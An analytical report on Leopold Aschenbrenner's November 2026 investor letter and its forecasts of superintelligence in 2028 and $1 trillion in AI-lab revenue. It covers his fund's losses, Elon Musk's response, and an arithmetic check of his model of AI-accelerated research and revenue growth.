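# Leopold Aschenbrenner's November 2026 investor letter and Elon Musk's reply

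## The fund, the letter and how it became public

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a 25-year-old German investor and former AI researcher. He runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people) that bets on rapid progress in AI. On 24 November 2026 he sent the fund's investors a 167-page letter. He forecast that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all intellectual work, from proving theorems and designing chips to law, medicine and finance, would arrive in 2028. He also expected the leading AI companies to take in more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and most of today's large companies to lose most of their value.

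The letter leaked within days. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, first mocked the fund, then wrote that Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence and robots but that timing matters greatly to an investor. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a summary of how much Silicon Valley and Wall Street now disagree.

### OpenAI and the dismissal

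Aschenbrenner comes from Berlin. He entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. Goldman (2025) describes his career after that in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on a small team that included Avital Balwit, who is now his wife and the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. The charity closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, which, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. He was on its "superalignment" team, which worked on how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

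OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Two months later he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at OpenAI at the time. He thought the real reason was an earlier memo in which he had described the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of its models and methods. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed much of the rest. Both sides accept that a document went to outsiders, but they disagree about whether sending it was an offence. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he also refused a departure agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, and gave up close to $1 million in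 shares by doing so. This bears on his sincerity, though it too comes from Aschenbrenner.

### The 2024 essay and its record

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay that made him famous well outside the field. AI researchers use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but he used it to mean an understanding of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work, such as accounting or programming, about as well as a skilled human. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

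Aschenbrenner based his argument on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He counted half an order of magnitude of growth a year, a factor of about 3.2, from more computing power and the same from better algorithms. Multiplied together, these make one order of magnitude, or tenfold growth, each year. He also allowed for "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step before it answers. He estimated that the total gain from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to 2027 would be about five orders of magnitude, as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

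He expected AGI to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. For example, a model might find a way to train its successor at half the cost. The successor, being more capable, would find the next saving sooner, and the time between improvements would keep shrinking. In the essay, this process leads from AGI to superintelligence. The 2026 letter describes the same process with nearer dates.

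The essay's technical forecasts did well when Dubach checked them against events up to May 2026. Aschenbrenner had written that models would gain enormously if they could work on a problem for far longer than a few minutes, and within months OpenAI released o1, a model built to reason at length. He expected new models to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on it when he wrote, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3%. He also named electric power as the main limit on American data centres roughly half a year before the consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its figures on the subject. Stephen Witt of *The New Yorker*, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), adds that spending on AI infrastructure has come to rival the American defence budget and that traditional software firms have struggled, as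 the essay predicted.

Dubach thinks that a careful reader of chip-industry research could have worked out most of these points one at a time. Aschenbrenner added the willingness to put dates on them and to claim that they would compound. That assessment seems fair, and the achievement is still considerable.

The political forecasts mostly failed. Aschenbrenner expected the United States government to bring the frontier labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, like the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, with trillions of dollars from Congress and the support of a coalition of democracies. By May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the money and no coalition had formed. He also expected tighter controls on chip exports, but the government loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a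 25% levy. The deadline for the national project has not passed, so that forecast could still come true.

Revenue grew quickly, but more slowly than Aschenbrenner had predicted. It is usually measured as a run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A lab that sells $5 billion of services in one month has a run-rate of $60 billion, even if it sold much less in earlier months. Aschenbrenner's essay predicted a run-rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Anthropic's was $81 billion in October 2026, according to his letter, as reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入*.

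The deadlines for two of the essay's largest forecasts have not yet passed. It predicts AGI by 2027 and, in a line The Free Press quotes, that by the end of the decade machines "will be smarter than you or I". So far, the record supports trusting Aschenbrenner on computing, power and test scores, and rather less on how institutions behave. The letter relies on his judgment of both, because its forecasts of revenue and share prices also depend on what customers, competitors and investors choose to do, which trends in effective compute do not determine.

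### The fund

Aschenbrenner announced the fund at about the same time as the essay. Its early investors included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecaster, became director of research. One investor asked Aschenbrenner why he had not started a venture capital firm, the obvious choice for someone who knows the labs. According to Goldman, he answered that AGI would affect the whole world economy, so only the largest and most liquid markets would allow him to profit from it fully.

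Sources differ slightly on when the fund began. kiankyars (2026) found a founding date of September 2024 on the fund's website and a first sale to investors on 1 November 2024 in a regulatory filing.

The fund's basic strategy was to buy shares in companies that supply the AI boom with chips, power and data centres, and to bet against companies that AI might hurt. The suppliers include neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A lab that is short of chips can rent them from a neocloud such as CoreWeave or Nebius while it waits for its own data centres to be built.

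An investor who takes a short position bets against a company, gaining if its share price falls and losing if it rises. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $100 and later buys one to return to the lender. The investor makes $30 if the price has fallen to $70 and loses $50 if it has risen to $150. The possible loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high a share price can rise.

The fund also used leverage, or borrowed money, to invest. An investor with $100 who borrows $200 can buy $300 of shares. If the shares rise 20%, the investor gains $60 on the original $100, before interest. A 20% fall loses the same amount, and a fall of one third wipes out the investor's own money, even if the shares recover the following month.

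The method worked very well for almost two years. The fund started with a little over $100 million in November 2024, passed $4 billion by early 2026 and stood at nearly $40 billion at the end of June, according to 晓静's (2026) article for Tencent's technology desk, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. Fortune (2026) puts the peak higher, at $45 billion. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, cites a figure from *The New Yorker* of more than 1,000% for the return from late 2024 to mid-2026. Returns explain only part of the nearly 400-fold growth, which also required a lot of new money from investors. The fund lost 67% in July 2026, and the letter is primarily Aschenbrenner's report to his investors on the quarter that included that loss.

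### What the letter claims

Much of the letter's argument relies on two business terms besides run-rate. The first is inference margin. Inference means running a finished model to answer customers, and the inference margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing this takes. If customers pay $100 and the computing costs $15, the margin is 85%. The margin excludes the cost of training the model, so a company can have a high inference margin and still lose money.

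The other is a moat, an advantage such as patents, software or expertise that keeps competitors from taking a company's profits. Nvidia's moat includes CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Customers who switch to a rival's chips may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code, so many prefer to keep buying from Nvidia.

According to 晓静 and 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner's main claims are that AI already speeds up AI research, so 2027 should bring about three ordinary years of progress, and that full superintelligence should follow in 2028. He expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to take over half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run-rate above $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but estimates that share prices allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. His preferred investments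 are Anthropic, memory chips and computing power for rent. Once superintelligence arrives, he expects it to destroy the competitive advantages of most established companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, and to leave about 400 of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 with little value. He expects bonds, property and gold to fall too, but the *Mona Lisa* to hold its value. In total, he predicts about $500 trillion of new wealth and the loss of about as much old wealth.

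### How it became public

The sources agree that the letter, the fund's fifth according to 凤凰网, is dated 24 November. The news came out in two stages, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, published by the technology site The Next Web. On 25 November, Anissa Gardizy and Peter Rudegeair of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September.

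The two figures are consistent because, according to Varun, the fund had gained 439% in 2026 before the third quarter. An investor who began the year with $100 had $539 at the end of June. The 65% loss reduced that to about $189, and left someone who joined in June with $35 of every $100 invested.

A stock analyst later posted the full letter online, as Truman Dickerson reported for *Business Insider*. Dina gives no date for the posting, but it probably came before 29 November, when 晓静 published an account with many of the letter's charts. Bradley Saacks, also of *Business Insider*, wrote about the 20 people the letter lists as new staff.

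Musk's posts came next. 凤凰网 dates the first to 29 November, Beijing time, and the second to a few hours later. Beijing is 16 hours ahead of California in November, so the first post may have appeared there on the 28th or early on the 29th.

Not everyone who wrote about the letter had read it. The *Journal* quoted from it, the *Business Insider* reports describe its contents at first hand, and 晓静 reproduced its charts. 凤凰网 gives many detailed figures but does not say whether it had the full text. Dina says The Next Web had not independently reviewed the letter, and relies on the *Journal*, *Business Insider* and the Israeli business site CTech. The two Chinese accounts give the most figures, but they translate Aschenbrenner's English, so they are unreliable for his exact words. Lutz and Varun draw mainly on Witt's profile of Aschenbrenner in *The New Yorker*, which appeared around the same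 time and contains forecasts he made in conversation.

凤凰网 reports two errors in the letter that the website FourWeekMBA found by comparing it with company filings. Aschenbrenner writes that Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash, but Anthropic's filing shows $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and the proceeds could account for some of the gap. Aschenbrenner also writes that Nvidia has guaranteed the computing company Sharon AI at least $4.9 billion in revenue. Sharon AI's filing gives the amount as at most $4.88 billion, depending on delivery and on how long the machines run. Sharon AI was the largest position in the fund's public filing for 30 September, at $440.7 million.

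## Aschenbrenner's argument for superintelligence in 2028

Aschenbrenner gets his 2028 date from a model of how fast AI improves. Many of his other forecasts, including the labs' revenue and Nvidia's fall, also depend on this model. The model has few parts, and its arithmetic is simple enough to check.

### The old pace

Aschenbrenner starts from the same growth rates as in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay. According to 凤凰网, he estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year over the past few years, roughly threefold from hardware and threefold from algorithms. The hardware gain comes from more and better chips, and the algorithmic gain from training methods that need less computing. For example, a method that reaches last year's test scores with a third of the computing has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

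One chart in the letter supports the hardware half of Aschenbrenner's argument. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 lists about fifty of his claims, and objects to most of them, in *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). It reads the chart as showing that working computing capacity rose from 0.5 gigawatts in 2024 to 7.5 in 2026. That is a fifteenfold rise in two years, or nearly fourfold a year, not counting any gains in computing per watt. 虎嗅网 does not say which companies the chart covers.

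Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to count progress on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain in effective compute is one ordinary year. A hundredfold gain is then two ordinary years. Hardware and algorithms each contribute half of an ordinary year's progress.

### The present speed-up

AI models now do part of the work on algorithms, including writing training code, looking for improvements and analysing experimental results. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms now advance two to three times as fast as they used to, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He relies on the labs' own figures for how much their staff use AI, and on an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of METR's estimate as roughly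 1.3 to 3 times.

Aschenbrenner's second estimate follows from the first if we average the pace of algorithms and hardware. If algorithms advance twice as fast, they gain threefold every six months, or about tenfold a year, while hardware still gains threefold a year. If the old pace of each counts as 1, the overall pace is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. If algorithms advance three times as fast, it is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Effective compute then grows about 32-fold a year in the slower case and 100-fold in the faster one, compared with tenfold before.

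If AI makes research three times faster, overall progress speeds up by much less, because chips still arrive at the old rate.

### Three years of progress in one

The fund's model forecasts two to six years of progress in 2027, measured at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the central forecast as "about three years of progress in one". Aschenbrenner compares this to repeating the whole advance from GPT-4 to today's models, starting from today's models.

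His figures also determine how fast algorithms would have to improve for this to happen. If hardware keeps its old pace and algorithms advance *a* times as fast as they used to, three years of progress in one year requires (1 + *a*) / 2 = 3, so *a* must be 5. The table gives *a* for other amounts of progress. This calculation and the ones that follow use Aschenbrenner's figures but are not his.

| Ordinary years of progress in 2027 | Pace of algorithms (old pace = 1) | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
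|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old trend) | 1 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5 (low estimate of the present pace) | 2 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 (high estimate of the present pace; low end for 2027) | 3 | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 3 (median for 2027) | 5 | about 300-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 6 (high end for 2027) | 11 | about 300,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The low end of the range requires no further acceleration. If algorithms keep improving at the fastest pace Aschenbrenner thinks they have already reached, they will make two years of progress in 2027.

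The median requires algorithmic progress to average five times its old pace over the whole year, about double the present pace. If it starts January at three times the old pace and speeds up evenly, it has to reach seven times the old pace by the end of December. The high end is much harder to believe because it would multiply effective compute by a million in twelve months, more than the 100,000-fold increase that Aschenbrenner estimated between GPT-2 and GPT-4 in his 2024 essay.

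His comparison with GPT-4 is slightly more ambitious than the median. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than three and a half years before the letter, and progress sped up towards the end of that period. Another jump as large as the one since GPT-4 would therefore equal closer to four years of progress at the ordinary pace than three, and algorithms would have to improve about seven times as fast as they used to.

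### The timetable

Aschenbrenner expects the extra speed to come from AI taking over the labs' research. He forecasts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He expects automated researchers better than any human to replace human researchers on a large scale by the end of that year, and full superintelligence to follow in 2028.

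These dates could produce the fivefold pace that the median requires. Suppose that by June half of the work needs no human time, and AI helps people do the other half two to three times as fast as before. The whole job then takes between a quarter and a sixth of the time it used to, so research runs four to six times as fast. Up to this point, the timetable therefore fits quite well with the forecast of three years' progress.

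By November, however, only 5% of the work is left for people, and the same calculation gives a pace of 40 to 60. A few weeks at that pace would bring the total for 2027 well above three years of progress. Aschenbrenner's median makes sense only if something other than human labour is holding research back by then.

The calculation also assumes that his percentages are shares of researchers' time and that work handed to AI takes no time. Both assumptions favor his argument. 晓静 describes the 95% as a share of research tasks, and the remaining 5% of tasks could take much more than 5% of the time. They might include deciding which of several very expensive training runs to pay for.

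The dates have weak support. According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he assumed the automation curve rather than fitting it to data. If he had extended past measurements, new ones could show early on that the forecast was going wrong, but his curve starts from a judgment about how automation will go. The June and November 2027 dates could each slip by a year without contradicting any measurement so far.

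He does extend measured data elsewhere. Anthropic's AI agents worked 0.2 hours for each hour of a human researcher's time in February 2026 and 19 hours by the end of August, and he projects 49 by the end of December. 虎嗅网 objects that this is the old method of drawing a straight line on a logarithmic scale, applied to a different quantity. But a straight line on that scale through those two points would pass 250 by the end of December, so his projection of 49 allows for a sharp slowdown. A better objection is that agent hours measure how much AI works, including time spent on ideas that fail.

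### Software first, factories later

Aschenbrenner divides the acceleration into two phases. The first is under way and concerns algorithms. Better algorithms let a lab train a stronger model on the chips it already has, and the lab can use them in its next training run. It does not have to wait for a new data centre, which needs transformers, gas turbines and a grid connection. 虎嗅网 notes that these take years to deliver.

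He expects the second, physical phase to start in 2028. AI would help to design chips and build chip factories and data centres, and robots would gradually take over construction and maintenance. Hardware progress would then speed up as well. If both halves of AI progress, algorithms and hardware, moved at five times their old pace, one calendar year would bring five ordinary years of progress, compared with three if only algorithms sped up.

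His timetable puts superintelligence at the very start of this second phase. Chip factories take years to build, so factories designed by AI could hardly contribute to a model trained in 2028. The date therefore depends almost entirely on better algorithms, running on chips that people designed and in data centres that people built. Robots and automated factories matter more for what he expects afterwards, such as the fall in property and gold prices.

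### Fifty times the code, twice the experiments

Aschenbrenner himself acknowledges the most important limit in the first phase. According to 晓静, he accepts that AI researchers can now write fifty times as much code but may run only about twice as many experiments. Experiments need scarce chips, and parts of the work still depend on human judgment and on decisions people must make in sequence.

If a researcher has an idea for changing how a model learns, AI might write the code in ten minutes instead of the three days a person would need. But the researcher still has to train a model to find out whether the idea works, perhaps on several hundred chips for a week, and colleagues want the same chips for their own tests. Faster coding doesn't shorten the training, and the researcher needs the result to decide what to try next.

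Aschenbrenner thinks such limits will slow the process without stopping it. That is plausible, but the process could continue and still fall short of the forecast three years' progress. Suppose algorithms improve in proportion to the number of experiments. Twice as many experiments would then give twice the old pace, which is the low end of his present estimate, and 2027 would bring 1.5 years of progress. To reach five times the old pace with that many experiments, researchers would have to learn 2.5 times as much from each one.

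AI could help with this by catching a bug before a week-long run begins, stopping a hopeless run on the second day, or finding a small test that answers the same question as a large one. Labs will also have more chips in 2027, but much of that benefit is already in the baseline, because the number of chips grew quickly in ordinary years too. A lab could give research a larger share of its chips, but it would then have fewer to rent or sell to customers, which would make Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast harder to meet.

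People who follow the field closely disagree about whether AI will acquire the research judgment it needs to learn more from each experiment. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large chip clusters within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) argues that this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would become more valuable as good code became easier to produce. If he is right, writing fifty times as much code would do little to speed up research.

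Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks that AI will have the ideas too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Aschenbrenner's timetable requires Patel to be right about research, and superintelligence to arrive nearer the early end of Patel's range.

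Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Aschenbrenner expects some compounding, but much less than this, so his median falls between that extrapolation and a simple continuation of the present pace.

### How much depends on each assumption

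The next table starts from the median forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the median forecast | Ordinary years of progress in 2027 |
|---|---|
| No change: algorithms at five times the old pace, hardware at the old pace | 3 |
| Hardware grows half as fast on the logarithmic scale (about 1.8-fold a year) | 2.75 |
| Hardware stops growing | 2.5 |
| Algorithms supply a third of ordinary progress instead of half | 2.3 |
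| Algorithms advance at three times the old pace | 2 |
| Algorithms advance at twice the old pace | 1.5 |
| Algorithms return to the old pace | 1 |

虎嗅网 objects that Aschenbrenner multiplies two trends, and that the slope of the product halves if either one slows. This is correct for the old trend if one of the two stops growing, since growth would then fall from tenfold a year to about threefold. The objection is weaker against the forecast for 2027, in which algorithms supply five-sixths of the progress. Even if hardware stopped growing, 2027 would still bring 2.5 years of progress, provided that algorithms kept improving at five times their old pace.

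The table treats hardware and algorithms as independent, but researchers need hardware to test algorithms. A shortage of chips or power would also mean fewer experiments and probably slower algorithmic progress, so hardware matters more than the table suggests.

The equal split between hardware and algorithms is also uncertain. Analysts can count chips, but they must infer algorithmic progress from how much less computing newer models need to reach the same result. If algorithms supply only a third of ordinary progress, they would have to advance seven times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in 2027.

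Small differences in the pace of progress move the date of superintelligence by years. Nobody knows how much more effective compute superintelligence requires, or whether more effective compute is enough. But if, for illustration, it would take six years from the end of 2026 at the old pace, it would arrive at the end of 2032. It would arrive at the end of 2030 at 1.5 times that pace, at the end of 2029 at twice the pace, and at the end of 2028, as Aschenbrenner expects, at three times the pace. The 2029 and 2030 dates assume no further speed-up from the present pace, as Aschenbrenner estimates it.

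### From an automated researcher to superintelligence

The detailed accounts of the letter give no separate date for AGI. In the letter's timetable, a superhuman automated researcher at the end of 2027 replaces the AGI milestone of the 2024 essay. The two are similar as Aschenbrenner uses the terms. According to 虎嗅网, he described AGI in 2024 as a system that could automate all the work he and his friends did.

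An AI could be better than every human at improving AI models and still not be superintelligent, because it could be worse than a competent lawyer at negotiating a contract. For superintelligence to arrive in 2028, automated researchers would have to close such gaps across essentially all intellectual work within about a year.

Aschenbrenner's argument draws on the order in which AI has mastered different fields. 虎嗅网 reports his estimate that AI is six to nine months further along in mathematics than in programming, and 12 to 18 months further along in programming than in other office work. As evidence, according to 虎嗅网, he writes that AI models have solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and that a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the one on the equations of fluid flow. In mathematics and programming, a computer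 can often check whether an answer is right, which gives a model clear feedback to learn from, but such feedback is rare in legal advice and company strategy.

His own estimate of the delay barely allows for 2028. If automated AI research is at a similar stage to programming and becomes superhuman at the end of 2027, other office work would follow 12 to 18 months later, between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029. The 2028 date holds if the delay is at the short end of that range, or if faster progress shortens it. A shorter delay would be consistent with the rest of his argument, since a year's delay would take four months if progress were three times as fast.

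Accounts of the letter differ on how confident Aschenbrenner is. Dina presents "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 as a firm forecast. Faisal writes that Aschenbrenner considers it plausible and stresses that the timing is highly uncertain, and 晓静 also describes it as a possibility. The more cautious reading fits his model better, because the model's range for 2027 is from two to six years of progress. In the illustration above, progress at the low end would delay superintelligence until the end of 2029.

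## The forecast of $1 trillion a year in AI lab revenue by the end of 2027

Based on his forecast of technical progress, Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run-rate above $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. 晓静's article refers to frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could include others, but the caption to its revenue chart names only those two. 虎嗅网 and 凤凰网 also give $1 trillion as the total for the two companies, so the figure excludes Google and the Chinese labs.

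Because the forecast is a run-rate, the labs would meet it by selling about $83 billion of services in December 2027. If sales grew steadily to that level from their November 2026 level, the two companies would take in about $450 billion over 2027. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* warns that a run-rate gives a flattering picture because it is based on the latest and fastest month, and that labs raising money have a reason to emphasize it. For example, according to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's prospectus shows $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at an annual rate, while the company's run-rate in October was $81 billion.

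Aschenbrenner expects most of the $1 trillion to come from Anthropic, in which his fund holds about $5 billion of shares. His base case for Anthropic is $600 billion to $780 billion, which leaves $220 billion to $400 billion for OpenAI. He also thinks Anthropic alone could come close to $1 trillion.

### From technical progress to sales

One of Aschenbrenner's estimates is a curve fit that he calls naive, according to 凤凰网. It extends the past relationship between AI progress and the labs' revenue to 2027. If AI makes three ordinary years of progress in one year, the two labs reach a combined run-rate of $6.3 trillion. He reduces this to about $2 trillion to allow for companies that are slow to adopt new tools.

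In the fit, revenue roughly quadruples with each ordinary year of progress. 虎嗅网 lists fourfold annual growth in lab revenue among the letter's trends, along with tenfold annual growth in effective compute. The two labs' run-rates now total about $131 billion. Reaching $6.3 trillion would require a 48-fold increase, equivalent to three years of growth at about 3.6-fold a year.

The same rule explains Aschenbrenner's claim that the market allows for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. He says investors expect Anthropic's run-rate to be $120 billion to $200 billion at the end of 2027, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times the October figure. If revenue quadruples in a normal year, that growth would take 0.3 to 0.65 of a year.

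To reach $1 trillion, the labs' revenue must grow 7.6-fold. By this rule, that would take about one and a half ordinary years of progress in 2027, rather than three. One and a half is the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of the present pace, so the revenue forecast could come true even if AI research got no faster than it is now, as long as revenue kept following progress as closely as before.

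Revenue may not keep pace if AI progress speeds up. Until recently, an ordinary year of progress took one calendar year, so the past data can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of time. Customers need time to adopt even good models. A bank that wants AI to review loan applications has to test it, satisfy its lawyers and regulators, connect it to its records and retrain its staff. If that takes a year today, it could still take most of a year when models improve three times as fast. Three years of progress in one year would then bring much less than three years of revenue growth. Aschenbrenner's reduction to $2 trillion is meant to cover such delays, but it still leaves 15-fold growth in about a year, nearly four times the usual rate.

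### A few percent of the world's office wages

Aschenbrenner also describes two ways customers could end up spending $1 trillion. In one, AI spreads from programming to law, finance, consulting, research, design and management. He puts the world's white-collar wages at about $30 trillion a year. Sales of $600 billion would be 2% of that, and sales of $1 trillion would be 3.3%.

Anthropic has used the same number in its pitch. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) compares this with the share sales of the dot-com era, when companies pointed to an imagined future market to justify a high price. In October 1999, the 199 internet companies that Morgan Stanley's Mary Meeker tracked were worth a combined $450 billion and had total sales of $21 billion. Brunicki, whom Fortune interviewed, says one difference is that many leading AI companies already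 have substantial revenue.

Aschenbrenner uses programming as his precedent, estimating that AI for programming brings in about $90 billion a year, or about 15% of American wages in software, IT and data science. He calculates that sales would be $3 trillion a year if other office work reached the level of programming. That is 10% of white-collar wages, compared with 15% for programming. Part of the difference may be that customers all over the world pay the $90 billion, while he compares it with American wages alone.

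The precedent of programming fits his timetable fairly well. He thinks AI's ability in other office work is 12 to 18 months behind its ability in programming, so by the end of 2027 it should be about as good at that work as it was at programming in the second half of 2026. For revenue to reach $1 trillion a year, employers' spending on AI as a share of wages would then have to be about a third of his figure for programming.

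虎嗅网 objects that the assumed percentage determines the result, and that companies adopted electricity and the internet more slowly than the forecast requires. The labs would also start from a very low level. If all of the $90 billion went to OpenAI and Anthropic, everything else they sell, including consumer subscriptions, would come to about $41 billion. That is 0.14% of white-collar wages, so this revenue would have to grow nearly 15-fold to reach 2% outside programming.

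The percentages understate how much work AI would have to do, because customers buy it to save on wages. If they pay a fifth of what the same work costs when people do it, sales of $600 billion would require AI to do $3 trillion worth of office work, a tenth of the world's total. But some of the spending will go on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as checking every contract a company has signed, and that part doesn't require a cut in wages.

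### Fifty thousand people with $20 million each

The other way to $1 trillion needs far fewer customers. If 50,000 people each used $20 million of Claude a year, Anthropic would take in $1 trillion from about 0.03% of the American workforce. 凤凰网 describes them as companies, but Aschenbrenner's comparison with the workforce shows he means people.

Nobody could spend $20 million a year on a chatbot by typing questions into it, because reading the answers takes too long. Most of today's AI agents are also limited by people's time, because a person has to give them instructions, check the results and correct mistakes. Aschenbrenner expects "highly persistent multi-agent" systems to remove much of this limit. In these systems, hundreds of agents work for days or weeks without waiting for a person. A manager agent stays active throughout to divide up and coordinate the work, and groups of agents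 pass their results to one another. One group might study a market while another develops a product for it and a third analyses sales data.

Spending then depends on how many agents a person has work for. A department of 300 agents running day and night costs $20 million a year at about $7.60 per agent per hour. The person in charge might check its work only once a day.

Aschenbrenner bases the $20 million on Anthropic, where he says some researchers already use Claude this heavily. 虎嗅网 reports about $2.2 million per person per month, or $26 million a year. But these figures value that use at the prices outside customers pay. Anthropic keeps about 86% of those prices after computing costs, so $20 million of Claude costs it about $2.8 million. The researchers' use shows that the work is worth about $2.8 million to Anthropic, but an outside company would need to find it worth the full $20 million.

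Even at OpenAI, use is much lighter. 虎嗅网 gives a figure of $380,000, compared with $2.2 million for Anthropic. If the OpenAI figure is also monthly, it comes to about $4.6 million a year, and 50,000 people at that level would bring in about $230 billion. Few ordinary employers could afford even that for many of their staff. Apple's revenue per employee was about $2.4 million in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, so giving just 1% of its employees $20 million of AI a year would cost about 8% of its sales.

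虎嗅网 complains that Aschenbrenner offers no data on whether other companies can replicate the top labs' heavy use of AI. He does give one example, his own fund, Situational Awareness, which runs hundreds of copies of Claude that share a task board. According to 晓静, the fund's bill peaked at $23 million a year and was about $18 million a year on 18 November, based on the previous 30 days.

The fund pays this bill as an outside customer, so it is better evidence of demand than Anthropic's internal use. But the bill covers a whole company. As Dina notes, the letter lists 20 people who joined in 2026 alone, so spending is probably around $1 million per person or less. At $1 million each, it would take a million people to reach $1 trillion. That is only about 0.6% of the American workforce, but the fund is not a typical employer. Its founder believes in AI more strongly than almost anyone, and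 its staff do research, which agents can do without any physical work.

### How fast the labs would have to grow

Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. The labs would have to double their combined $131 billion about every four and a half months to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

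The two figures are not quite comparable. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft keep part of what customers pay for models bought through them. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a lab can record either $100 or $80 as revenue. Anthropic records the full amount, and Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts the share of Anthropic's revenue from these sales at 48%. Axios reported in October 2026 that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI also included cloud sales in full. On that basis, the two labs together have about $151 billion and would need to grow 6.6-fold instead of 7.6-fold to reach $1 trillion.

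If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to reach $950 billion, nearly 12 times its October figure. Its revenue would need to double every 3.9 months. Since early 2025 it has doubled every 3.3 months on average, so growth could slow a little and Anthropic would still reach $950 billion.

Anthropic's pace of growth changed sharply during 2026, which the average doesn't show. Fortune puts Anthropic's run-rate at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The next table shows what the run-rate would be at the end of 2027 if Anthropic kept growing at its pace in different periods, counting 14 months from the end of October 2026.

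| Pace that continues | Doubling time | Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to end of July 2026 ($9 billion to $65 billion) | 2.5 months | $4.2 trillion |
| Early 2025 to October 2026 ($1 billion to $81 billion) | 3.3 months | $1.5 trillion |
| Needed if OpenAI stays flat | 3.9 months | $950 billion |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 (revenue up 45%) | 5.6 months | $460 billion |
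| End of July to October 2026 ($65 billion to $81 billion) | 9.4 months | $230 billion |

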